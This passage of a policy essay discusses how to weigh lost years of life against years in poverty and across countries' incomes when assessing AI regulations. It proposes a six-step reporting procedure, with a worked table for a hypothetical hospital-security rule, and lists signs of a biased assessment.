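Decerf and colleagues conclude that θ lies between 0.5 and 1, so a year of life lost is as bad as one to two years in poverty. Showing some respondents photographs of poor households made little difference, and neither did adjusting for the online respondents being more educated than the general population. Another version of the question, in which the drug cost half the household's income, gave lower figures, mostly between 0.4 and 0.6, which Decerf and colleagues treat as lower bounds. All these answers are about an imaginary drug, and people might choose differently if they were really ill.

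A range this wide can still settle some questions. Decerf and colleagues estimate that in 2020 and 2021 the Covid-19 pandemic caused 4.7 extra years of poverty and 2.1 lost years of life per 100 people worldwide. The two losses are equally bad at a θ of about 0.44. θ is above that in the survey, so poverty was the larger loss globally. In upper-middle-income countries the break-even θ was above 1, so deaths were the larger loss.

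An assessor could use the same method for AI. Suppose a rule saves 100,000 years of life in a country but delays a farming tool, keeping 150,000 people in poverty for another year. The break-even θ is 0.67. This is within the survey's range, so the survey doesn't settle whether the rule does more good than harm.

### Whether one country can answer for another

Respondents in the seven-country survey judged poverty in their own country. The poverty line was $950 per person a year in Nigeria and $16,800 in the United States. The American line is more than 13 times Nigeria's average income, so an assessor who applied it and the American θ to Nigeria would conclude that nearly everyone there loses most of the value of each year they live. Nigerians, asked about their own line, gave the lowest θ of the seven countries.

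Decerf and colleagues also use θ in a measure of life expectancy, where a year lived in poverty counts as 1 − θ of a year lived out of it, or a quarter at their central value of θ = 0.75. An assessor who valued lives this way would count saving a poor person's life for much less than saving a richer person's, and governments could object as they did in 1995. Decerf and colleagues' separate formula for adding up losses is safer for this purpose because it counts every lost year of life equally.

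A country's survey answers are a good guide to trade-offs among its own people, for example when a health ministry chooses between AI safety checks and cash support for poor families. Voters in a rich country can decide how much of their own money to spend on helping people elsewhere, but they can't consent to a risk on those people's behalf. If a British survey found that people cared little about deaths in Kenya, British companies would be no more entitled to cause them.

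Analysts should estimate η and ε and publish the evidence, but a national government should adopt the weights for its own assessments, because it makes the decisions and has to answer for them. It should do so in general guidance, before any particular rule is under discussion, and invite comments from the countries its rules affect. Those countries can supply local values and object in public if the weights treat their people badly. People abroad would still have no vote, so the published assessment should let them redo the calculation with other weights.

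### A reporting procedure

An assessor can make that possible in six steps:

1. Before estimating the effects, publish the weights and say which total will guide the decision.
2. Report deaths and other effects by country in natural units, such as people injured, jobs lost or patients treated.
3. Give the total under at least four schemes: domestic effects only, everyone unweighted, one VSL for everyone, and equity weights.
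4. State the reference income and who pays the costs.
5. Give the break-even weight, at which the verdict changes.
6. List the effects without a price, who bears them and why they have no price.

The second step follows the US National Academies' *Valuing Climate Damages* (2017), which recommended breaking down the social cost of carbon by region and sector, in both money and natural units such as deaths or crop losses. Natural units are easier to compare with the underlying research than dollar figures are, and estimating them takes fewer assumptions. They also allow assessments to include effects that nobody can price. According to the report, the ideal level of detail depends on the evidence and the decision. For AI, the evidence will often support only a breakdown by groups of countries with similar incomes.

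Suppose a rule requires developers to stop their models from helping criminals attack hospitals. Its effects over a year might look like this:

| | Home | Abroad |
|---|---|---|
| Income per person | $60,000 | $3,000 |
| Deaths prevented | 10 | 100 |
| Ransoms and repairs avoided | $100 million | $15 million |
| Cost of the rule | $300 million | None |
| Patients whose records stay private (no price) | 2 million | 500,000 |

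With the same values for a death as in the worked cases, the totals are:

| Scheme | Total |
|---|---|
| Domestic only | −$110 million |
| Everyone, unweighted | −$50 million |
| Uniform VSL of $2.16 million | +$53 million |
| Equity weights, η = 1, reference income $60,000 | +$1,090 million |

If people abroad have full standing, the rule breaks even at an η of 0.20 and passes at any η in the usual range. The assessment puts no dollar value on privacy. On domestic effects alone, the rule would break even if keeping a patient's records private were worth $55, so a reader who values privacy more than that can support the rule without counting anyone abroad.

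Blomquist also wants analysts to show net benefits for each group, so that decision-makers can weigh efficiency against distribution, but would base the main estimate on conventional market values. A total based on those values is a poor choice for the main result when incomes differ as much as they do across countries.

The full procedure takes time, and Bressler and Heal point out that weighting requires data on the incomes of the people affected. For a minor rule, it may be enough to report the effects in natural units and a break-even weight.

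### Signs of a bad assessment

Readers should be suspicious if the weights seem to have been chosen after the result was known. They can check whether the guidance is older than the assessment and whether the same agency used the same weights for its last few rules. If the weights have changed without explanation, readers can recalculate the result with the old ones.

Using one weighting scheme for costs and another for benefits is also a bad sign. An assessor can test for this by checking that a dollar has the same weight whether a given person pays it or gains it. Standing, meaning whose costs and benefits count, needs the same test. The AI Act's assessment covered foreign companies' compliance costs but had no row for harm to foreign individuals.

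Reporting a single total with no breakdown is a fault that is easy to spot but hard for readers to correct, because they can't tell who loses or apply other weights. For example, the unweighted total of −$50 million for the hospital rule combines a loss of $110 million at home with a gain of $60 million abroad.

### Whether several totals give officials too much choice

An official with four totals can pick the one that supports a decision already made. In the two worked cases, no single scheme approves the testing rule in both, but an agency that favours regulation could approve it both times by citing the domestic total in case A and the equity-weighted total in case B. An agency that opposes regulation could likewise choose totals that reject the rule both times.

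The agency should commit to one weighting scheme in advance, so that it doesn't pick whichever of the four totals it prefers. Publishing only one total wouldn't prevent this, because the agency could still calculate all four in private and publish its favourite. If it later relies on a different total, it should have to explain why in writing. It should also keep a public list of the total that decided each rule, so that readers can see whether it changes schemes to suit the result.

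In a comment on the draft American circular, GW Regulatory Studies Center (2023) raises a different worry, that weighted figures next to conventional ones could confuse the public about how officials reach decisions. It also warns that weights make a value judgement look like a scientific finding. Both risks are real. A long table of weighting schemes would add to the confusion, but assessors can limit it by printing the deciding total first and keeping the others to a few lines. Reporting the break-even weight helps with the second risk, because readers can see how strongly they would have to favour one group for the verdict to change, and judge for themselves whether they do.
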